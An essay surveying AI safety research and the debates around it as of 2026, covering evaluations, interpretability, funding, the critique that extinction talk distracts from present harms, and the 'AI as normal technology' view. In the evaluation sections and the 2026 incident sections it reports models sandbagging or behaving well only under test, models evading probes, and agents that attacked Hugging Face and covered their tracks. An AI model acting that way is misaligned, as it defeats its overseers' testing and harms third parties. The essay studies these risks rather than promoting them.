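1. Developers filter weapons-related material out of the text on which they train a model.
2. Researchers run "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.
3. Others try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model in a way that later training cannot easily restore.
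4. Companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for.

On cyberattacks, Casper and Mindermann say new models abruptly raised the number of real weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Because this helps whoever gets to the weaknesses first, the two researchers call for tools that favour defenders and for faster repairs, especially in critical infrastructure.

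The survey's requirement that a solution cover nearly all AGIs matters especially for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the network so that anyone can run and alter it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. So even if a careful company keeps its own model closed, a similar one without protection may be available within about a year. This is the main reason resilience, which includes reporting incidents and hardening infrastructure, has become its own research subject.

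### Testing models and looking inside them

Safety frameworks work only if someone can tell when a model has become dangerous. Testing for this, known as evaluation, barely existed in 2014. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue, lists 34 papers from that year on measuring models' abilities in general, 13 on whether models can carry out long tasks alone, 11 on whether they understand their own situation, and six on weapons of mass destruction.

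The tests are getting harder to trust. Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and may then hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only during the test. A model that hid a dangerous ability would never trigger the safeguards its developer had promised. Yoshua Bengio said in a 2026 interview in the newsletter Transformer that several such worries were "only theoretical until this year". *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers, mentions more basic problems, including tests that use a fraction of the computing power models get in real use and benchmarks on which the models have overtaken the experts who grade them.

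Because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, researchers can also study what happens inside it. This work on the inner workings of neural networks is called *interpretability*, and for years its most ambitious goal was to explain a network completely. Some researchers have turned instead to what they call *pragmatic* interpretability. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes this as work on concrete safety problems with lightweight tools, which researchers test on stand-in tasks without first explaining the whole network. They hope to quickly build monitors that can detect, for example, a model's hidden goals.

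Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has made this change. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named Anthropic's work on whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested as an influence on his thinking. One of the light tools is the probe, a simple program that learns to detect one concept in a network's internal activity, such as suspicion of being tested. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken that activity, which they call steering, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

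A leading team's change of course suggests what researchers now think is tractable, but it does not show that the light tools will be good enough. The Seoul account also mentions probes that a model learns to evade, and a monitor that a model can evade is most likely to fail in the case people worry about.

### The slow route to losing influence

The survey argued that people might lose power to AI by depending on it more each year, but it listed few studies of how this happens, and some now exist. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and that it encourages people to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Tens of millions of people use AI companions, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but several other studies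 found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

All of this concerns individuals and jobs. Studies of students or freelance writers provide little evidence about the risk raised in the survey and by Critch and Krueger, that whole societies could become unable to take decisions back from machines. Bengio told Transformer that another part of the subject, companies using AI to entrench monopolies or politicians using it to hold on to power, gets less attention than it deserves.

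### People, money and papers

According to one count, organisations working on AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy in September 2025, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The count misses many people in universities and in China who do similar work under other names, and probably includes some people at broad institutes who do little of it. The real number could easily be twice as high. MIRI, which published the survey, is no longer among the technical groups because it has turned to advocacy.

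Funding has grown faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The funders it covers total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain, partly because it includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy that the compiler calculated by doubling a half-year's giving. It also leaves out spending by companies and governments.

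Casper and Mindermann say that investment in AI this year is on track to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, which would make the philanthropic funding well under one per cent of that investment. A few donors supply most of it. Coefficient Giving gets nearly all its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. TNW, a technology news site, expects future giving to depend heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth.

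The best figures on what researchers publish come from Silva and Oduro, who wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected main-programme papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language technology and three on ethics and society. A language model used the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers to sort them by main focus into safety, ethics, reliability or everything else. It then rechecked the safety and ethics papers with more detailed instructions and discarded those that raised the concern only in passing. This left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

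The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4%. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, but only about as fast as the conferences grew, so safety papers outnumbered them in 2025.

Silva and Oduro count only 28 safety papers, or 1.3% of the total, on the topics closest to catastrophic risk: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous abilities, two on control and one on biological risk. Another three topics make up 72% of the total, with 761 papers on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on training models to behave as people want.

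That figure understates how much research people do because they fear a catastrophe. It leaves out 113 papers on overseeing systems that may be more capable than their overseers and 37 on the theory of agents, which would bring the share to about 8%. Critch and Krueger's point about abstracts applies too, since worries about catastrophe may motivate an interpretability paper that never mentions them. The sample also excludes journals, workshops, company reports and the conferences' separate programmes for datasets and benchmarks, which probably include many tests of dangerous abilities. The count does show that catastrophe is seldom the stated subject of peer-reviewed work, even in the field that became known for studying it.

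Silva and Oduro also checked whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They found that 11% of safety papers did, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some of this gap follows from the definitions. The model classified a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups, and it did not count a mention of catastrophic risk, or of "harmful content" in general, as a mention of social harm. The 11% figure for safety papers is more informative than the gap, and it hardly changed as the field grew. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers on race in the whole sample, three described the harm in the language of safety.

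To test the sorting, Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat part of it. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep at the first reading, and fairly well on social harm. They agreed only moderately, after correcting for chance, on which papers were central enough to count. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original model in 96 of them. The growth in safety papers is in little doubt, because such errors would have to change greatly from year to year to produce it. Small counts are less reliable, and they omit papers that discuss race or extinction only in the body.

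## The case that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Silva and Oduro counted papers because they think AI safety has drawn research and political attention away from harm that AI already does. Many critics agree, but for different and independent reasons. Some say that people have limited attention. Others object to who decides which harms count as catastrophic, to the beliefs the field grew out of, or to a way of talking about machines that hides the people behind them.

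### Attention as a scarce resource

The argument is older than the present debate. In *If and Then*, a paper mostly about nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) described a bad habit among ethicists of moving from something that might happen to something people must do now. For example, one may reasonably say that if medicine could ever make people immortal, withholding it might amount to murder. The mistake is to drop the "if" and call anyone who doubts the research today an accomplice to murder, though nobody has shown that immortality is possible. Another of his examples is the claim that lawmakers must prepare to hold machines criminally responsible, in case intelligent machines come to act for themselves.

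Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on "incredible" futures, especially when those futures distract them from changes already under way. In a footnote he contrasted his examples with the warning that global warming could put the Netherlands under water. He did not object to that warning, because it led people to ask whether the warming would continue and whether anyone could stop it. He objected to people who skip such questions.

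Much early writing on AGI did skip them. That is harder to say of the field in 2026, when researchers test whether models can detect that they are being watched and forecasters debate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Nordmann also distrusted forecasts that only extend a curve of accelerating progress. Some forecasters still do this, but others now check their curves against records of how AI companies use their own models, which is close to the scrutiny he wanted.

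Daniel Dennett's version of the argument did not depend on AGI being implausible. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, a reply to Chalmers's paper on the singularity, Dennett (2012) called the subject an "imprudent pastime" because it deflected attention from a much more serious threat. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) wrote that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." People were about to hand control of their affairs to machines that could not think, and each step made sense at the time. A calculator is better than pencil and paper, and a satellite navigator is better than a map. Once a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. People would credit such programs with understanding the programs lacked, and would lose the skills needed to manage without them.

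Dennett gives limited support to people who want to talk about discrimination or surveillance, because he was predicting a disaster for civilisation. His prediction closely resembles Sotala and Yampolskiy's gradual route, in which people depend on machines until they can no longer take back control of decisions. He differed from them mainly in expecting the machines to be stupid. That assumption has become weaker as AI has improved, and his signature on the 2023 extinction statement suggests that he no longer considered the subject a waste of time.

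In June 2023, a few weeks after that statement, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. According to Swoboda and colleagues, they also complained that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race and lets a few technologists and executives dominate the debate.

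Other critics made similar points at about the same time:

- Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, called the existential story a diversion. She said that people who had invested heavily in AI companies were the ones spreading it.
- Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, wrote that dwelling on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects now. They noted that computing already accounted for more emissions than aviation.
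- AI scientists, among them Nuria Oliver and Bernhard Schölkopf, argued in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating* that hypothetical dangers divert attention from documented ones, so the complaint does not come only from ethicists.
- Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now."

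BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well", and that a biased algorithm or a privacy breach looks trifling beside human annihilation. This could happen even if people had unlimited attention, because the comparison itself makes the smaller harm look unimportant. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter," which is true but would also justify never discussing anything else.

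The argument that attention is scarce depends on three conditions. Attention must be limited where it matters, such as in a parliament's timetable or a research budget. Talk of catastrophe must draw attention away from present harms rather than from other subjects. The work it displaces must also be worth more than the work it makes possible. Whether the second condition holds has to be measured.

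Price and Connelly (2023) reject the distraction argument in *Nature and the Machines*. Huw Price had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Matthew Connelly was its director when they wrote. They find it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once, and they point out that present harms and catastrophic risks are connected. If algorithms that addict people to their phones are damaging mental health, for example, society will cope less well with every other threat. This is a fair reply to someone who says that nobody should discuss extinction. It is less convincing about institutions, because a legislature that has time for only one AI bill must choose what goes into it.

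Their other reply is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that the seals on its boosters might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but the engineers whom Richard Feynman consulted put the real figure at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price and Connelly suggest the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on what is acceptable.

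It is not clear what one "flight" would be for a technology that people build once and then keep running, so that number cannot be taken literally. But Price and Connelly need only the weaker claim that *Nature*'s editors could not have known that the risk was negligible. If the risk is even 1%, scarce attention cannot justify silence about it, though a person who believes in the danger could still argue that it gets too large a share of attention. The *BMJ* complaint holds however large the danger is, because smaller harms still matter to the people who suffer them.

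### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro build on the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist. Wynter argued that the modern West treats the white, prosperous Western man as if he were humanity itself, and defines everyone else, Black people above all, as less than fully human. Silva and Oduro apply this to AI, arguing that the boundaries of AI safety determine "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias." In 2023 *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks that Gebru had described in the paper over which she lost her job. He replied that digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination." Silva and Oduro think such answers use "humanity" to mean people whose troubles do not include racism.

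Critics of the focus on catastrophe point to well-documented present harms. Researchers have found face-analysis programs with much higher error rates for some groups, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models with hidden prejudice against a dialect. Silva and Oduro argue that anti-Blackness is catastrophic because it served to justify slavery and colonialism and reorganised the world's labour and land for the benefit of a small elite.

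The historical claim is hard to dispute. Slavery and colonial conquest killed many millions of people and would pass Sotala and Yampolskiy's threshold of ten million deaths. That does not make a biased hiring program a catastrophe by the same measure, but the measure is a choice, and it favours sudden events. If a flawed medical system used everywhere caused 50,000 extra deaths a year, most of them among poor patients, it would take two hundred years to reach ten million, and most safety frameworks would never cover it. Singling out disasters from which the world might not recover is a reasonable purpose for the threshold, but someone had to choose that purpose, and Silva and Oduro point out that companies designed their frameworks internally rather than through public debate. Nvidia's framework sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an independent ethics committee, so other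 companies could do something similar.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) begins with the idea that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of racist hiring software is safety research. Many safety researchers would probably accept the definition if asked, but the paper gives evidence that they often speak and act as if it were false.

Some critics go further and attribute the focus on extinction to self-interest. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which describes the charges each camp makes against the other, includes the claim that AI will probably not hurt the elite until it has hurt everyone else. On this account, rich people worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster their money cannot protect them from. This may be partly right about motives, but it is a poor guide to what deserves attention, because extinction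 would also kill everyone the elites had neglected.

The sociology behind these charges comes largely from Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes people who worry about catastrophic AI as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines how this community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and takes a job building large language models. The student still reads the community's forums in the evening, and gradually sees that the community is shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI. Money also helped sustain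 the community, including large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The community outlasted the fund's collapse.

Silva and Oduro, drawing on this work, call the community dynamic but "insular", with its own vocabulary and sources, most of them outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

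Outsiders have good reason to discount agreement within an insular group, because people who read the same forums do not form their opinions independently. They have less reason to discount Hinton, Bengio or the mathematicians of the Royal Society, who made their careers elsewhere and came to the subject late. AI ethics is insular too. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in both ethics and safety collaborate mostly within their own field, and Silva and Oduro themselves accept that AI ethics has often treated moral questions as matters of Western theory with universal answers.

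Almost all of this would remain true even if AGI did threaten to kill everyone. Governments and companies would still have to decide which lesser harms to test for, and people from a narrow circle would still make those decisions. Sociology does not show how large the danger is, though. Ahmed and colleagues present their study as an aid to evaluating the community's claims, and those claims still have to be evaluated.

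### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet, published a special issue on AI and power. In its introduction, which Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. The best-known paper in the issue is by Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They trace the ambition to build AGI to a family of beliefs that they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for:

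- *transhumanism*, the belief that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits
- *extropianism*, which looks forward to settling space and creating many kinds of posthuman mind
- *singularitarianism*, the expectation that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon
- *cosmism*, which is close to extropianism
- *rationalism*, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
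- *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence to find the ways of doing the most good
- *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

The argument traces the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. After Darwin, Francis Galton and his followers sought to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. That first wave of eugenics declined, and a second pursued similar ends through new technology. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. People from transhumanist circles then did much to make AGI a goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, adds that the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As a result, it argues,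 the movement's systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its members avoid accountability. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope instead.

The thesis applies to people who want AGI as well as those who fear it. Gebru and Torres see the hope of paradise and the fear of apocalypse as two parts of one belief, since a technology able to remake the world could also destroy it. Silva and Oduro add that believers have kept building AGI despite this fear, which has made them more determined to build it first.

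This history is partly right. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk did appear in a journal founded as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The obvious reply is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, and researchers use both to show that algorithms discriminate. If an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, it could do so whatever the people who first warned about it believed about heredity.

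The reply works well for claims of fact, but an argument's origins can still matter in two ways. First, readers who cannot check an argument have to trust the people making it, and those people's history is relevant to that trust. Second, origins matter when a claim is partly about values. Bostrom's wide definition treats never becoming posthuman as a disaster, and people have reason to accept it only if they share something of the transhumanist ideal. Gebru and Torres therefore have a real objection to counting lost posthuman futures as disasters, though a much weaker one to counting deaths.

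Ozy Brennan objects that the TESCREAL bundle lumps together people who disagree. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays AI is to blame for deaths. Both appear on Torres and Gebru's list. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, which the label can help an outsider notice, much as Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the beliefs as accepting them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

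Torres's moral objection to longtermists is that they care more about trillions of people who might never be born than about the eight billion alive, and so might sacrifice the living. Brennan answers that most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades, so it threatens the living too, and that the real disagreement is factual. In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could cause extinction in thirty years. Brennan is right about the dispute over AI, but a longtermist and someone who cares only about the living could still disagree about how much to give up for a very small reduction in risk.

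Gebru and Torres's history of the ideology behind the warnings could be entirely correct and the danger still real. For that history to count against the warnings, they would have to show that people believe the warnings because of the ideology and have no independent grounds. That is hard to show when the warnings now come from people with so many different backgrounds. Torres also agrees that technology is dangerous. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, at the present rate of development, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if," and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

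### Machines that take the blame

Much AI depends on poorly paid workers, many in poorer countries, who label data and check outputs. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine "the machine is sentient and that there are no humans involved," and that this is part of a concerted effort to hide what is going on.

The Nation's October 2026 essay *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* takes a harsher example from war, drawing on a 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. He also reported that other automated systems, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked those people so that the army could bomb them at home, usually at night and with their families. One source told him that he spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving it. The army has denied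 that it uses AI to identify militants and has described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's account is right, the system worked as the army intended. The essay, which calls the campaign a genocide, argues that fear of AI out of control helps people avoid thinking about AI that does what its users want.

The same writer quotes Richard Seymour, a radical author, who says that ascribing human agency to machinery is "always a political act" because it obscures the fact that the purposes in any technology are human ones. This is right about Lavender, where saying that "the algorithm" chose the targets would excuse commanders. But it is too strong as a general rule. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents' goals came from training that people had designed, but they were not the goals those people intended. An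 account limited to human purposes could not describe this.

The demand for human accountability does not depend on Seymour's rule. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible if it bites, even though nobody ordered it to. Likewise, a company that builds a system it cannot control is responsible for what the system does, because the company chose to build it. The demand would therefore still hold if catastrophic risk were real, and it would matter more. The writer in *The Nation* seems to see this. The essay calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and argues for nationalising the companies and agreeing on international limits, but adds that controlling weapons is not enough unless the people who commit crimes with them are also punished.

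Some critics draw a more ambitious conclusion, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the "argument from human frailty". They argue that AI threatens humanity only where people are careless, greedy or malicious. They add that society has good reasons to curb those failings anyway, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues raise several objections. Researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous. If every bad outcome counts as a human failing, including the unforeseen result of many separate and sensible decisions, then the first claim is true of all technology and we learn nothing useful about AI from it. The argument also depends on AI being like other technologies, though a superintelligence might leave people only one chance to respond correctly. And people may be unable to curb their failings well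 enough to manage the danger.

Talk of autonomous machines also affects whom journalists treat as experts. In October 2026 the British magazine Prospect looked back at the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Its writer found it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher had set off a public panic with claims others had made for years, and was dismayed that so few reporters asked where the claims came from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow" when Hinton told the programme that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

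The linguist Emily Bender complained in the same article about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters take people from the industry at their word, whether they promise marvels or predict doom, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box" or leave them out. Bender had already written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in Scientific American in 2023, that company laboratories misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. In the later article, she argued that countering the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued that if governments write rules around a "future fantasy", they lose sight of where power lies now.

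The *Prospect* writer overstates some points, such as the claim that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well. The breadth of the mathematical results that alarmed the Royal Society's fellows counts against that claim.

Price and Connelly argue that decision-makers should listen to their experts, as far as they can identify them, and should not dismiss a messenger for bringing bad news. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction above 10% has no comparable record of failures to work from. People who build a system have a better idea of what it can do and how often training goes wrong, and that knowledge deserves a hearing. But they have no special insight into how governments, armies and markets will use the system, or into who should be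 allowed to own it.

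## The case for studying the dangers without the extinction framing

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, agree with many critics that warnings of extinction do harm. But they think that AI could make very large disasters more likely and that governments have barely prepared for them. Other researchers think today's harms could add up to a catastrophe, and some want one field to study both today's harms and catastrophic risks.

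### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, over a period of decades.

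Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps. Electric generators spread for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around electric power. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A sepsis prediction program that Epic sold to hospitals looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

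Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey about where to intervene. The survey focused mainly on ways to give powerful AGIs good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. They draw on methods from ordinary engineering, such as audits, strict limits on access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold.

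Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about disasters that start from weaknesses societies already have. In an October 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they use pandemics as the main example. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, several times the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID, governments paid for only a fraction of what the panels thought necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

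Narayanan and Kapoor consider computer security worse, because people who work in it have no habit of modelling catastrophes. Companies spend enough to limit everyday losses, but markets underprice rare attacks whose costs would fall mostly on other people. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe attacks backed by states. Narayanan told Princeton undergraduates five years ago that a chain of failures could bring down almost the whole internet for a long time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the possibility deserves study, though they find his wording somewhat exaggerated.

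If AI amplifies existing weaknesses, it makes sense to repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A criminal can ask an AI model to summarise someone's public posts, and then separately ask it for a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model cannot determine how the criminal will combine the answers. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The equivalent defences against biological weapons are screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

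They call this approach resilience, the ability to take a shock and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they explain why governments neglect it. Resilience requires legislators, many agencies and many private organisations to work together, which the US government does badly. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies, and the restriction is morally satisfying because it falls on the people who created the risk. This account of the politics is plausible, but it weakens their case. If governments would not spend a dollar or two per person on pandemics after 11 reports, it is hard to see why they would now protect every school, hospital and power grid against AI.

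### Why they object to warnings of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings of human extinction from AI are sincere but wrong, and that these warnings make AI less safe. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, they saw the public debate settle into two positions, one that extinction was a real and imminent danger and the other that the people warning of it were exaggerating on purpose.

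Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument that the warnings are wrong with the best-known thought experiment in the field, an AI that has the goal of making paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. They reply that nobody would give such a machine the chance, because organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

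A more capable AI system might pretend to be well behaved until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models already deceive people to some extent, but they treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it lying, and other protections would remain if they missed something. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to doubt their reassurance, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and developers are supposed to give systems more responsibility based on good behaviour in tests.

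Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the warnings' effect on attention and, more distinctively, on policy. People who expect superintelligence often want very few organisations to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, as with nuclear weapons, and think it would backfire. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but many organisations already know how to build AI models, so a leak or a cheaper training method could undo the policy. While the policy lasted, a flaw in one model would affect every product that relied on it, and a few companies would hold a great deal of power.

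Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, while an AI that is good at finding weaknesses in software can attack other people's computers as readily as it can repair its owner's.

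The two sides agree on more policies than their arguments suggest, as this table shows:

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Open release of powerful models and more competition | Spreads defences and limits monopoly | Could release something nobody can control |
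| Licences and limits on who may build powerful AI | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | May be necessary |

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and think three of them would help under either view. They cautiously recommend the fourth, which includes open models and competition, and want governments to stay ready to change course. They doubt that compromise is possible on the last two rows, because one policy centralises control to protect against superintelligence and the other spreads control to protect against ordinary abuses of power.

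*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two people who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse, takes a similar line. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies are closer at hand. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, so they offer a reason for suspicion rather than an argument about the technology.

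### The argument after the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from its use, so the pace of progress inside laboratories did not directly matter. But the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

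They still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents misbehaved visibly and covered their tracks badly when they were still far from able to do serious harm, so companies and the public had a warning. But people only hear about the agents that get caught. A growing number of incidents is evidence that clumsy agents are being noticed, but it is little help in estimating how many agents hide their misbehavior well.

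The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience may fail against an opponent that adapts. Human attackers adapt too, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer about them. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders also gained by running them on their own systems, where they have better access than an intruder. Unlike these programs, an AI attacker decides for itself what to try next, and its owner can run thousands of copies. One security company says it recovered an attack system that looked up new techniques whenever an attempt failed, according to TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*. Higgins, in *AI agents introduced added danger, insecurity in 2026*, reports that attackers using agents have kept their advantage over defenders, partly because fewer rules and company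 policies slow them down.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede some of this. They wrote in May that an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change its habits, and they now think agents may soon make large-scale hacking possible. They propose spending urgently on defence. That is sensible as long as defenders can keep up. If AI came to outperform people at both attack and defence, defenders would have to rely on AI systems as capable as the attackers. Their safety would then depend on whether those systems did what people wanted, so even resilience would require solving the alignment problem.

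The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are among the most alarming, disputes the argument about speed in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members say the pace depends on the fastest adopters rather than the most careful ones. Few hospitals had bought complex AI tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The adopters who matter most to their forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can start using a new model to design its successor the day the new model is ready, without asking a regulator. They accept that progress would then be continuous, but compare it to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps and is still too dangerous to ski down.

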